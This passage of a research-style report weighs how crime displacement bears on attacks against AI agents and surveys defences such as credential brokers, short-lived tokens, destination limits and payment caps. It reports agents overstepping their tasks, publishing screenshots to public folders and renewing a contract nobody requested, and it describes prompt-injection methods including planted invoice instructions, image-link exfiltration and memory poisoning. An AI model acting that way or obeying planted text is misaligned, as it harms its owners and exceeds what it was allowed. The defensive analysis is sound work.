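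Offenders also prefer places, targets and methods they already know, so displacement should become less likely as the alternatives become less familiar. Of the convicted burglars whom probation officers interviewed for the Kirkholt project, 77% had walked to the house they burgled. Learning something new can also take time. After gates closed off the backs of houses in one area, burglars came in through the front more often, but not immediately. Burglary in the area still fell substantially.

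Finally, another opportunity has to be within reach. If the local supermarket improves its security, a shoplifter who takes the occasional item there is unlikely to travel to a distant one instead.

By all three predictors, people who attack agents for money seem likely to move to other targets. They have often invested in tools or skills, and someone who can write a convincing fake invoice for an assistant can probably write one for a bookkeeper. The next target may already be on their mailing list. A prankster who wanted to see one assistant talk nonsense has less reason to try another target. But criminologists have rarely tested these predictors directly, even for ordinary crime, so the predictors are more useful for deciding where to look for displacement than for estimating how many attackers will move.

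### Displacement that nobody could detect

Ken Pease, one of the Kirkholt researchers, raised an objection that applies to all of these findings. Burglars who stop burgling might turn to different crimes in different places, some to robbery and others to cheque fraud or drug dealing. Clarke and Weisburd quote his conclusion that in that case "even total displacement would be undetectable", because it would be indistinguishable from normal variation in crime rates.

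A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a project prevents 100 burglaries and all 100 offences reappear, spread evenly over 20 combinations of crime type and place that each have about 400 offences a year. Each count rises by 5, but chance alone would typically move it up or down by about 20. Adding the 20 counts together doesn't make the rise much easier to detect, because the total goes from 8,000 to 8,100, while chance would typically move it by about 90.

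Pease's objection means that a study that finds no displacement has ruled it out only for the places and crimes it examined. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that the published counts may therefore be too low, and gives the example that offenders could switch to internet fraud without researchers noticing. Researchers could also miss the change if people who now attack AI agents moved into romance scams, fake shops or stolen parcels, because each of those already has many other offenders. The objection does not show that such displacement happens, however, and it applies equally to benefits that spread thinly.

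## What happened when online crime stopped paying?

Someone who steals card numbers online resembles the workshop's thief more than a burglar does. Both work from a distance, want money and can use software to repeat an attempt thousands of times. Banks have spent two decades making such thefts pay less, and they publish figures on the results. The comparison is indirect, because these criminals deceive people or misuse payment systems rather than plant instructions for a language model. But of the crimes researchers have measured, online fraud is probably the most similar to attacks on AI agents.

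### Chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card gives every reader the same data. A thief who hides a small reader in a cash machine can copy that data onto a blank card, and a shop that reads only the stripe can't tell the copy from the original. A chip holds a secret key that never leaves the card and uses it to compute a new code for each payment, so recording one payment doesn't let the thief make another. Chips are an example of what criminologists call denying benefits, because the thief can still copy the stripe, but the copy is worthless in a shop that requires the chip.

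The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, attributes a long fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to chips in cards. The fall also depended on other countries adopting chips, because thieves typically used copies of British cards in places that still relied on the magnetic stripe.

| Fraud on UK cards | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards: losses | £36.9m | £4.7m | −87% |
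| Counterfeit cards: cases | 108,597 | 18,477 | −83% |
| Remote purchases: losses | £432.3m | £423.5m | −2% |
| Remote purchases: cases | 1.44m | 3.20m | +122% |

In remote purchase fraud, a thief uses stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by post, where no card reader checks the chip. Remote losses fell slightly over this decade while counterfeit losses collapsed, even though remote fraud is the obvious next crime for a counterfeiter. The number of remote cases rose by 1.76 million, but only about 90,000 counterfeit cases disappeared. If each of those had become one remote case, they would explain about 5% of the rise.

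However, these figures start in 2016, when British shops had already been using chips for about ten years. The table therefore shows the end of the decline in counterfeiting but not how thieves first reacted to chips, when displacement may have been larger.

Remote fraud can also grow without displacement, because more card payments give thieves more opportunities. UK Finance's ratio of card fraud to card spending fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025. Together with the loss totals, this implies that spending grew by about 42%. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about £614 million in 2025, but it was £423.5 million. The ratio covers every kind of card payment, so it can't isolate online shopping, but losses on purchases from British websites were also almost the same in 2025 (£250.8 million) as in 2018 (£254.4 million). These figures show no excess remote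 fraud over this period to attribute to displaced counterfeiters.

### Stolen card details without the passcode

Chips in payment cards did not stop fraud using card numbers typed into websites. Strong customer authentication was meant to prevent this. It requires two kinds of proof from the customer, such as a password and a code sent to their phone, so card details alone are no longer enough to buy from a shop that applies it. The European Union has required it since 2020, according to a European Central Bank announcement (ECB, 2025). British banks brought in similar checks.

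EBA (2025), the European Banking Authority's announcement of the same joint report, concludes that authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially card fraud. An earlier edition, described in The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments*, found lower fraud rates on authenticated card payments than on unauthenticated ones. This comparison isn't a fair test of authentication, since banks choose which payments to check. For transfers between bank accounts, the pattern can reverse, with more fraud on authenticated payments. The report's likely explanation, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025), is that banks apply the checks more consistently to large or risky transfers.

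Borders seem to matter here, as they did for chips. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher on some cross-border payments. Thieves may be using stolen card details at shops that European rules don't cover, although cross-border payments could be riskier for other reasons.

In Britain, remote purchase losses fell by 20% between 2020 and 2023, from £452.6 million to £360.5 million, then rose by 17% over the next two years. According to UK Finance, criminals now trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, which they use to make purchases or add the victim's card to a digital wallet. This is a fairly clear case of displacement to another method, because a thief has no use for a passcode unless the bank asks for it.

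Thieves also take less each time. The average remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, and UK Finance gives authentication some of the credit. In the terms of the attacker's calculation, *V* fell by 56%. But the number of successful frauds, *N* × *p*, rose by 122%, and

2.22 × 0.44 ≈ 0.98

so the thieves' total takings hardly changed. London's thieves stole less of a product when its price fell, whereas online card thieves stole more often as each theft brought in less. Cheap attempts would explain the difference. If attackers of AI agents behave the same way, a lower card limit could lead to more small thefts instead of fewer thefts.

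Authentication can't have caused the whole change, though. Two-thirds of the fall had already happened by 2020, when the average was £187, and people may be making smaller purchases online. Thieves haven't lost interest either. Attempted card fraud, including both what banks stopped and what they missed, rose from £1.60 billion in 2016 to £1.93 billion in 2025.

### When the victim sends the money

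Suppose the workshop's owner receives an email, apparently from the timber supplier, with new bank details for this month's bill. The owner logs in, enters the passcode and sends £4,000 to a criminal. This is authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades someone to make the payment themselves. It is the human counterpart of borrowed authority. Authentication offers little protection against it, because the bank correctly confirms that the account's owner is making the payment.

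Many people in banking think criminals turned to manipulating customers into authorising payments because authentication blocked the alternatives. A commentary published by UK Finance describes criminals bypassing the banks' controls in this way. The explanation is plausible, but the annual losses are only weak evidence for it.

| UK losses, £m | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
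| Remote purchase fraud | 452.6 | 412.5 | 395.7 | 360.5 | 412.5 | 423.5 |
| All unauthorised fraud | 783.8 | 730.4 | 726.9 | 708.7 | 744.2 | 703.4 |
| Authorised push payment fraud | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

If card thieves were switching to authorised fraud, it should rise when remote purchase fraud falls. That happened in 2021. In each of the next four years the two moved in the same direction, down twice and then up twice. Five annual changes can't rule out displacement, especially since the pandemic disrupted the first. UK Finance has no comparable figures for authorised fraud before 2020.

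The amounts don't match either. Authorised fraud grew by £156 million between 2020 and 2025, while all unauthorised fraud, including card fraud and break-ins to bank accounts, fell by £80 million. Even if all £80 million had shifted to authorised fraud, that would explain only about half the growth. Online advertising and social media may explain some of the rest, since 66% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 began online.

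The case for displacement is stronger within authorised fraud. In redirection scams, like the one on the workshop, the victim means to pay a genuine business or person and the criminal redirects the money. Banks can now compare the name the customer enters with the name on the account, and they show warnings before a payment. Redirection scams fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while losses rose on scams where the payee was fake from the start, such as fake investments, sellers and romantic partners. A name check doesn't help there, because the victim is paying the person they intended to pay.

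Again, though, the rise was much larger than the fall. Losses to false payees grew by about £113 million in 2025, while redirection losses fell by about £21 million. UK Finance points out that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, so some of the losses it recorded in 2025 came from scams that began well before then.

The European figures leave the same question open, because fraud grew faster in transfers, where authentication helps less, but card fraud also grew. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, and the EBA reports that manipulation of payers is increasing. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts fraudulent transfers at €2.5 billion, up 24%, and card fraud at €1.3 billion, up 4%. Another A&O Shearman summary, *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025), gives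 €2.2 billion for transfers.

So some criminals have probably moved from stealing card details to persuading victims to pay, but most of the growth in authorised fraud could have happened anyway. Comparing banks or countries that introduced authentication at different times, as was done with police areas that joined the scrap metal scheme early and late, would give much more convincing evidence.

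Britain has also changed who bears the loss. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and payment firms to repay eligible victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. In the first year, firms repaid 88% of the losses covered. Repayment doesn't itself reduce the criminal's payoff, but the rule could do so indirectly, because banks now lose money when they let criminals collect payments in their accounts.

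An independent review that the regulator published in July 2026 found that the policy had reduced fraud losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the fall at £73 million. However, UK Finance recorded a 19% rise in authorised fraud in 2025. Some of the difference may be due to coverage, because the rules apply only to payments between UK accounts by consumers, very small businesses and charities, while UK Finance also counts larger businesses and payments abroad.

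### Cutting spammers off from the banks

Around 2010, a lot of spam advertised cheap pills and pirated software. The spammers worked on commission, typically 40% of each pill sale, for affiliate programmes that ran the shops and took customers' payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied an attempt to cut off those payments, rather than block the advertising as email filters were meant to do.

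Nearly all customers paid by card, and a seller can't take cards without a bank to process them. The same group had earlier found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam in its sample. A seller could replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank took weeks and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue for months and may keep it if the account closes.

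From November 2011, companies bought goods from the sites that were abusing their brands. They identified the account that took the payment and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank holding the account. McCoy and colleagues had been placing their own test orders with 40 programmes for about two years. They matched these orders against roughly 170 complaints and found that the account usually disappeared within 30 days.

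| The next test order after an account fell out of use | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. Whether they also put sellers out of business depended on the product. For software sellers, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints were followed by no more successful orders, compared with 8 of the 44 without. For pharmacies, the counts were 4 of 32 with complaints and 26 of 141 without, so complaints did not make a pharmacy more likely to stop selling. These numbers are small, and some orders may have failed only because the seller recognised a test purchase.

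McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because one large manufacturer targeted every programme and then each new account a programme opened. A Russian-language forum user soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. Complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, and pills brought in more money. Even so, someone advertising pills complained in March 2012 that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

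The surviving sellers adapted in ways that lost them customers. Some pharmacies asked buyers for photo identification to keep out investigators, and one advertiser said only about 10% of orders then went through. Others sold generic drugs in place of Viagra and Cialis, because only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse. Two programmes that sold software kept their banks by dropping the products of the manufacturer that had complained. Pharmacies also disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of their payments with the wrong label rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by mid-2012.

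The test orders ended in July 2012, about eight months after the software campaign began, so they show that persistent complaints could cripple a trade for months but not whether it later recovered. McCoy and colleagues also followed the sellers, not the spammers, who could have started advertising something else. Some support comes from another market, services that knock websites offline for a fee. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that undermining payments to these services could limit what they were able to do.

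For AI agents, this approach would work best against attackers who need a bank. The fake software licence that Zscaler found cost $3 by card or a small amount of ether, and a card network could block only the card payments. Spam sellers who tried accepting Bitcoin in 2012 failed, apparently because shoppers wouldn't use it. An agent that already has a cryptocurrency wallet may be more likely to pay that way than those shoppers were.

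### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs demand money to unlock files they have encrypted or to keep stolen files private, and many do both. They earn nothing from a victim who refuses, and refusals have become common. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, found that 23% of the victims it handled paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a record low in the second quarter of 2026, with 15% paying when the gang had stolen data without encrypting anything. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without a payment.

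Coveware's clients may be unusually well advised, so other victims may refuse to pay less often. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 technology and security managers whose organisations had been attacked, found that the median ransom payment had dropped, but this doesn't measure how many victims refused to pay. Victims pay less often when attackers only steal data, probably because they can still open their files and would be paying only for a promise not to release the data.

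The number of attacks does not seem to have fallen along with the payments. FinCEN (2025), an analysis by the US Treasury's financial crime unit, uses reports from banks and other financial firms. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counts both payments to known gangs and the victims that gangs name on public websites.

| | Payments | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN, 2023 | $1.1 billion | 1,512 reported |
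| FinCEN, 2024 | $734 million | 1,476 reported |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | $892 million | about 5,300 claimed by gangs |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | $820 million so far | nearly 8,000 claimed by gangs |

FinCEN's figures show that payments fell by a third in 2024, while incidents fell by only 2%. Police action against two gangs may have contributed to the fall in payments, as the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) notes, along with victims' refusals to pay.

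Chainalysis' more dramatic figures, a 50% rise in claimed attacks and an 8% fall in payments, should both be read with caution. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* explains that Chainalysis first put total payments for 2024 at $813 million, then raised the figure as it identified more payments. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million, in which case the gangs' income would not have fallen.

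The count of attacks has a different problem, which is that it can rise just because more victims refuse to pay, since gangs mostly name victims who haven't paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives Chainalysis' payment rate as 63% in 2024 and 29% in 2025. If gangs named every victim who refused and nobody else, 100 attacks would have produced 37 names in 2024 and 71 in 2025, a 92% increase with no increase in attacks. Gangs don't follow that rule exactly, but refusals could explain part of the 50% rise.

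The same caution applies to the latest records. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks between July and September, while *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives almost 3,000 for the same months. Still, none of these sources shows a clear fall.

Attacks have also become cheaper. Many gangs buy access from brokers who have already broken into a company, and The Record reports that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 to $439 between 2023 and 2026. A gang that pays less for each attempt can afford to have more victims refuse to pay. If prices hadn't fallen, lower payment rates might have driven some gangs out, so the figures don't prove that gangs are indifferent to the reward.

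Gangs also seem to be changing their methods. According to Coveware, more of them now skip the laborious step of encryption and only steal data, although Sophos found encryption increasing among the organisations it surveyed. One gang, Silent Ransom, phones staff at law firms while posing as technical support, and its members have even walked into offices to copy files. But victims have learned that a gang can keep the data after being paid, as police discovered when they took over LockBit's systems in 2024. Coveware expects some gangs to return to disrupting victims' systems because the income is more predictable. If it is right, victims' refusal to pay for silence would push gangs towards a more damaging crime, which would be malign displacement.

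It is less clear whether gangs have changed whom they target. Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) interprets Chainalysis' research as showing that gangs are turning to small and medium-sized firms because large ones refuse to pay. The Record, describing the same research, reports that the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 and links the rise to gangs concentrating on larger victims. Both may be happening, since Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies and expensive, targeted attacks on large ones. Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026) reports that the ten biggest gangs now account for less than half of the attacks, so there may be no single trend.

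### Comparing the four cases

How well each case predicts attacks on AI agents depends on what the attacker wants. The card cases are the closest match for stolen credentials. A thief can't use a stolen password if the supplier rejects it from an unfamiliar machine, much as a thief can't use a copied magnetic stripe in a shop that requires a chip. The spam case fits attackers who have to collect payments. Ransomware is a looser comparison because the victim decides whether to pay, usually after days of negotiation, whereas an agent may hand over the money in seconds.

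| Case | Reward removed | Direct effect | Where offenders went | Time taken | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards | Use of copied cards in shops | UK counterfeit losses down 87% from 2016 to 2025 | Countries without chips, and perhaps remote purchases | Many years, as chips spread abroad | Strong for the direct effect, weak for displacement |
| Strong customer authentication | Use of card details without a second proof | UK remote purchase losses down 20% from 2020 to 2023 | Passcode theft, and perhaps authorised push payment fraud | Losses were rising again by 2024 | Moderate for the direct effect, weak for the move to authorised fraud |
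| Complaints to spam sellers' banks | Card payments from customers | Software sales collapsed, pharmacies were disrupted | New banks, mislabelled payments, generic drugs | Accounts usually closed within 30 days; orders ended after about 8 months | Moderate, from small numbers |
| Refusal to pay ransoms | Payment from most victims | Lower payment rates, but little or no fall in total income in 2025 | Perhaps data theft without encryption; mixed evidence on victims | Methods were still changing in late 2026 | Weak, because attack counts rely on gangs' claims |

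## How can an agent be made less valuable to an attacker?

The workshop can let its assistant use passwords without seeing them, much as a chip card can be used without revealing its secret key. It can also restrict what the assistant reads, where it sends information and how much it spends. Each of these measures still leaves an attacker something to take and makes the assistant somewhat less convenient for its owner.

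### Passwords that leak without an attacker

An agent can leak passwords it has access to even when nobody is trying to steal them. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read every variable on the computer (the named settings that programs look up) and leaked live passwords. It read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. This is only one case, and the account may come from a vendor, since the article, from November, carries a tag for a product of the security company NordLayer.

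Counts of exposed passwords and keys suggest that leaks through coding agents are not isolated events. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) explains that when a developer tells the coding agent Claude Code to always allow a command, the agent saves the exact command in a hidden file. If the command contains a password, so does the file, and a developer who publishes the project may publish the password with it. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 1,122 passwords, keys and other secrets in one type of settings file on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It found another 1,160 in older versions of files, shared settings and chat transcripts. Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) gives a higher total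 of 2,539 secrets, across 1,994 projects, for the same investigation.

These secrets are a tiny part of a much older problem. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed in 2025, up 34% in a year, and that code written with AI help leaked them at twice the human rate. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) gives GitGuardian's 2024 count as 23.8 million, which would make the increase about 22%. The paper also points out that finding a secret doesn't show that it still worked or that anyone used it. People who code with AI may work on different kinds of projects, so the doubled rate doesn't prove that the AI tools caused the leaks.

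Agents can also leak other private data without being attacked. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations. Developers had asked their agents to show what a change looked like before and after, but GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach pictures to a proposed change. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that the agents instead created public folders, put the screenshots there and linked to them. Some screenshots showed customers' billing records. In 93% of cases the folder was under an employee's personal username, where a company's checks would not find it.

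Making an agent better at resisting planted text would not have prevented any of these leaks, because none involved a malicious instruction. Withholding the password from the agent, or blocking it from creating a public folder, would have prevented them whatever the cause. The attacker's profit formula leaves out this advantage of payoff reduction.

### Brokers that log in for the agent

A credential broker is a separate program that keeps the passwords and logs in on the agent's behalf. When the workshop's assistant orders timber, it sends the order to the broker without a password. The broker checks the order against its rules, adds the password and passes the order to the supplier. The broker also removes any credentials from the supplier's reply before the assistant reads it. Because the assistant doesn't have the supplier password, it can't follow an instruction in the forged invoice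 to send it.

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that also limits what the agent can request. The agent first asks for temporary permission to do one kind of thing, such as sending one type of request to one address. For each request, the broker checks that the permission hasn't expired, that nobody is replaying an old request, and that the contents have the approved format. It adds the key only if the request passes these checks. When the agent runs commands on another computer, the broker also checks that computer's identity and allows only commands that begin in an approved way.

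In scripted tests with prompts designed to make agents reveal a key for a web service, two comparison systems that gave the agent its key leaked it every time, and the CapSeal broker never did. The tests showed no improvement in protecting keys used to log in to other computers or in preventing misuse, because none of the three systems leaked those keys or carried out a forbidden action with a key. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.2 milliseconds to a remote command, which nobody would notice. A greater inconvenience is that developers have to change some ways of working, such as forwarding a login from one computer to another.

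Vendors have begun selling brokers and publishing their own tests of them. In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI ran 16 checks on the company's broker. A program running in the agent's workspace logged in to GitHub but couldn't find the key in its settings, in the usual files or in its own requests. The key also didn't appear in the responses from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but none was a prompt injection attack. Kenney and colleagues describe the study as small and suggest testing the broker on an established injection benchmark next.

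In one reported failure, the broker put the key for an economic data service in the wrong part of the request, so the service refused it. The key stayed secret, but the agent couldn't do its job. An owner who uses a broker therefore has to set it up correctly for each service and update it when a service changes its login.

A fooled assistant can still ask the broker to do anything the rules allow. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats with and without their broker, on a scale up to 25. The rating for a password pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for an agent with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These are the vendor's own judgments, not measurements, but the smaller fall makes sense because a broker hides the key to the timber account without changing what the account can do.

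The broker's rules therefore matter as much as keeping the keys secret. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare in which the broker limits how often an agent can send requests, where it can send them and how large they can be. An audit had found the organisation's keys scattered across configuration files, some of which any user of the computer could read. Gathering the keys in the broker makes them easier to guard, but anyone who breaks into it can take them all. In June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face found that someone had accessed secrets it stored for its users' applications without authorisation, and advised those users to replace their keys.

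A broker also cannot protect a password that the owner pastes into a chat with the assistant, because the chat history, logs and saved notes may each keep a copy.

### Tokens that expire

Many services let software log in with a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. An ordinary token works for anyone who has it, but its owner can make it less valuable to an attacker by limiting how long it lasts and what it can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends starting each job with a token that records who asked for the work and what the work covers. The agent's software then exchanges that token for short-lived ones, each for a particular service and action.

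Suppose the workshop's assistant gets a token that lasts 15 minutes and can place only one order. A thief who stole a permanent password and kept it for 30 days would have 2,880 times as long to use it. The token's short life might reduce the thief's gain by much less than that, because a program can use a stolen token within seconds. It mainly stops thieves who want to sell the token or use it later. The one-order limit offers more protection against a thief who acts quickly.

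Short-lived tokens also interrupt honest work. If a job takes longer than expected, the assistant has to get a new token, and if the job needs another permission, someone has to grant it. To cut off access, the workshop would need to be able to both stop the agent and cancel its tokens. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may not cancel a token it has already passed to another service, while cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way.

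### Tokens that work on only one machine

A service can also refuse a token that arrives from the wrong machine. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out an internet standard for this, RFC 9449. The software that logs in keeps a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check signatures made with the private key.

1. The software asks for a token and proves that it holds the private key.
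2. The service issues a token tied to the public key.
3. For each request, the software signs a short message containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and rejects the request if anything doesn't match.

A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature, which requires the private key. This protection works only if the key is stored where nobody can copy it. If it is in an ordinary file that the assistant can read, an attacker can plant text asking the assistant for both the key and the token.

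The standard doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the software that holds the key, because the attacker can have that software sign new requests. Fett and colleagues treat this threat as out of scope. They do address a related attack, in which the attacker has the software sign messages dated in the future and uses them later from another machine. The service can prevent this by requiring each message to include an unpredictable number that the service has just supplied.

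A thief who steals the workshop's token can't use it to order timber from another computer, but an attacker who fools the assistant can still have it place an order from the workshop's own. The signature also doesn't cover the contents of the order, so it wouldn't reveal a changed delivery address. Having to log in again after replacing the computer is a minor nuisance for the owner. It is a bigger obstacle that the workshop can't use the standard unless the timber supplier supports it.

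### Limits on data and destinations

The workshop's assistant needs only this morning's invoices, not ten years of customer letters. A separate program could pick out the invoices and pass on only those. It could also answer a narrow question, such as whether an invoice matches an order, without showing the assistant the order book. An attacker who fools the assistant then gets the material for one task instead of the whole mailbox. But the assistant can no longer find an old quotation that a customer mentions. This protection also weakens during a long session, because the assistant accumulates material from each task.

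Restricting where the assistant can send information protects whatever it reads. The workshop could set its network software to block connections to everyone except the supplier, the accountant and the delivery company. The restriction has to cover less obvious routes than email. For example, a fooled assistant might display a picture whose web address contains the card number, and the attacker's server would record the number when the picture loaded. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen AI products from which researchers had shown they could steal data in this or a similar way. The companies usually fixed the problem by blocking the route the data used to leave.

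Destination limits fail when an attacker can read something at an approved destination. A list that included GitHub would have allowed the leaked screenshots through, because the agents published them there. The limits also stop a browsing agent from visiting sites that nobody listed in advance, which is much of what people want it to do.

Without either kind of limit, a browser agent can leak its user's login credentials. In June 2026, the security company LayerX tested six AI browsers and browser plug-ins, using a harmless file in place of real credentials. All six copied the file and sent it to the attacker, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. LayerX recommends that a browser ask the user before its agent reads anything from a logged-in account. If the browser asks only before the agent sends something, the agent may already have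 read private data, and according to OpenAI's guide, approving each outgoing message doesn't prevent a leak through another permitted route.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison combined these ideas into a warning about what he called the lethal trifecta. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. The workshop's assistant has all three, so a thief could email it a request to forward any password-reset messages and then delete them. Removing any one of the three would stop the theft.

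The trifecta covers only stolen data, however. An assistant that obeys an instruction to delete files or divert timber does harm without sending any private information to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, tries to cover these cases as well. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy material.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
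- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise it or the developer must have another reliable check. The workshop could follow the rule in three ways.

| Property removed | What the assistant does | What an attacker can still try | What the owner loses |
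|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads email only from known senders | Break into a known sender's mailbox | Automatic replies to new customers |
| B | Compares public timber prices without logging in | Plant a false price | Automatic orders |
| C | Reads invoices and drafts payments for approval | Get the owner to approve a misleading draft | Payments while the owner is away |

An agent's permissions can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. Any planted instruction it picked up online is still in its session history, but the agent can no longer send the internal data out.

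Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) because it also covers an agent's power to change things. But he soon objected on Hacker News (simonw, 2025, in *New prompt injection papers*) that Meta's diagram marked an agent with A and C but not B as "safe". Such an agent can still do damage without seeing any private data. Meta later changed the label to "lower risk".

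The disagreement is about what counts as a sensitive system. Meta's example of an agent without B runs in a test environment, where nothing it changes matters. If B is read that strictly, Willison's objection fails. But a developer might reasonably decide that the workshop's public social media account isn't sensitive because it holds no private data. The former employee who wants the assistant to insult customers would then need it to have only A and C.

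It is also unclear whether an agent changes something, in the sense of property C, when it saves notes for itself. This matters because the rule applies to one session at a time. A planted instruction could enter the notes in a session when the assistant has no access to the supplier account, then take effect in a later session when it does. Developers could guard against this by treating saved notes as untrustworthy material, but the memory would then be less helpful.

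Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples, not test results, and warns that a user may approve a request without reading it. It recommends the rule until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Models have become much harder to fool since Meta published the rule, but persistent attackers still get through, so developers have not yet met Meta's condition for dropping it.

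### Limits on payments

OpenAI's guide recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to the effect they are meant to control. For limits on money, that usually means at the bank, the card issuer or the shop, where the assistant can't change the rules. Different kinds of limit stop different attacks.

A single-use card number draws on the workshop's real card but stops working after one payment. The issuer can also tie it to one shop and one amount. A spending cap can apply to each payment, each day or both. With a list of approved payees, the bank sends money only to accounts the owner has already checked.

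Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed purchase mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorised. The user signs the exact basket and price if they are present, or otherwise signs conditions beforehand, such as "oak boards, no more than £400, by Friday". The shop and the payment company can then check the purchase against the signed mandate, which a fooled agent can't alter without invalidating the signature.

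A delay gives the owner time to cancel a payment. The bank might hold each payment for a day and notify the owner.

| Limit | What a fooled assistant can still do | What the owner loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use number | Make one bad purchase, or reveal the number before using it | Automatic renewals, and some hotel deposits | The assistant can request as many numbers as it likes |
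| Spending cap | Spend up to the cap | Larger purchases without help | A cap on each payment doesn't limit how many there are |
| Approved payees | Buy the wrong thing from a genuine supplier | Quick purchases from new suppliers | The assistant can edit the list |
| Signed mandate | Buy something poor that meets the conditions | Time spent signing, and room to improvise | The user signs vague conditions or a misleading basket |
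| Delay | Start a payment that the owner may cancel | Urgent purchases | Nobody reads the message |

Like the passcodes that British banks require, the mandate can show that the right person approved a payment, but not that the person understood it.

Caps depend on how soon someone notices. For a thief who has a reusable card number,

largest loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

With a daily cap of £100, a workshop that reads its statement once a month could lose about £3,000, compared with £100 if it checked every day. Reading the bank's messages daily therefore limits the loss as much as cutting the cap to about £3 and still checking monthly.

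Even a payment that passes every check may not be one the owner wanted. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be acceptable, but the renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. OpenAI would have a person approve new commitments while routine invoices go through automatically. It also recommends that software enforce essential limits and that AI reviewers only supplement them.

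Strict limits can backfire if they get in the way too often. OpenAI warns that people may turn to tools with fewer controls when legitimate work becomes difficult. A workshop owner who tires of the limits might give the assistant a personal card with no cap, which would leave the workshop worse off than a looser cap.

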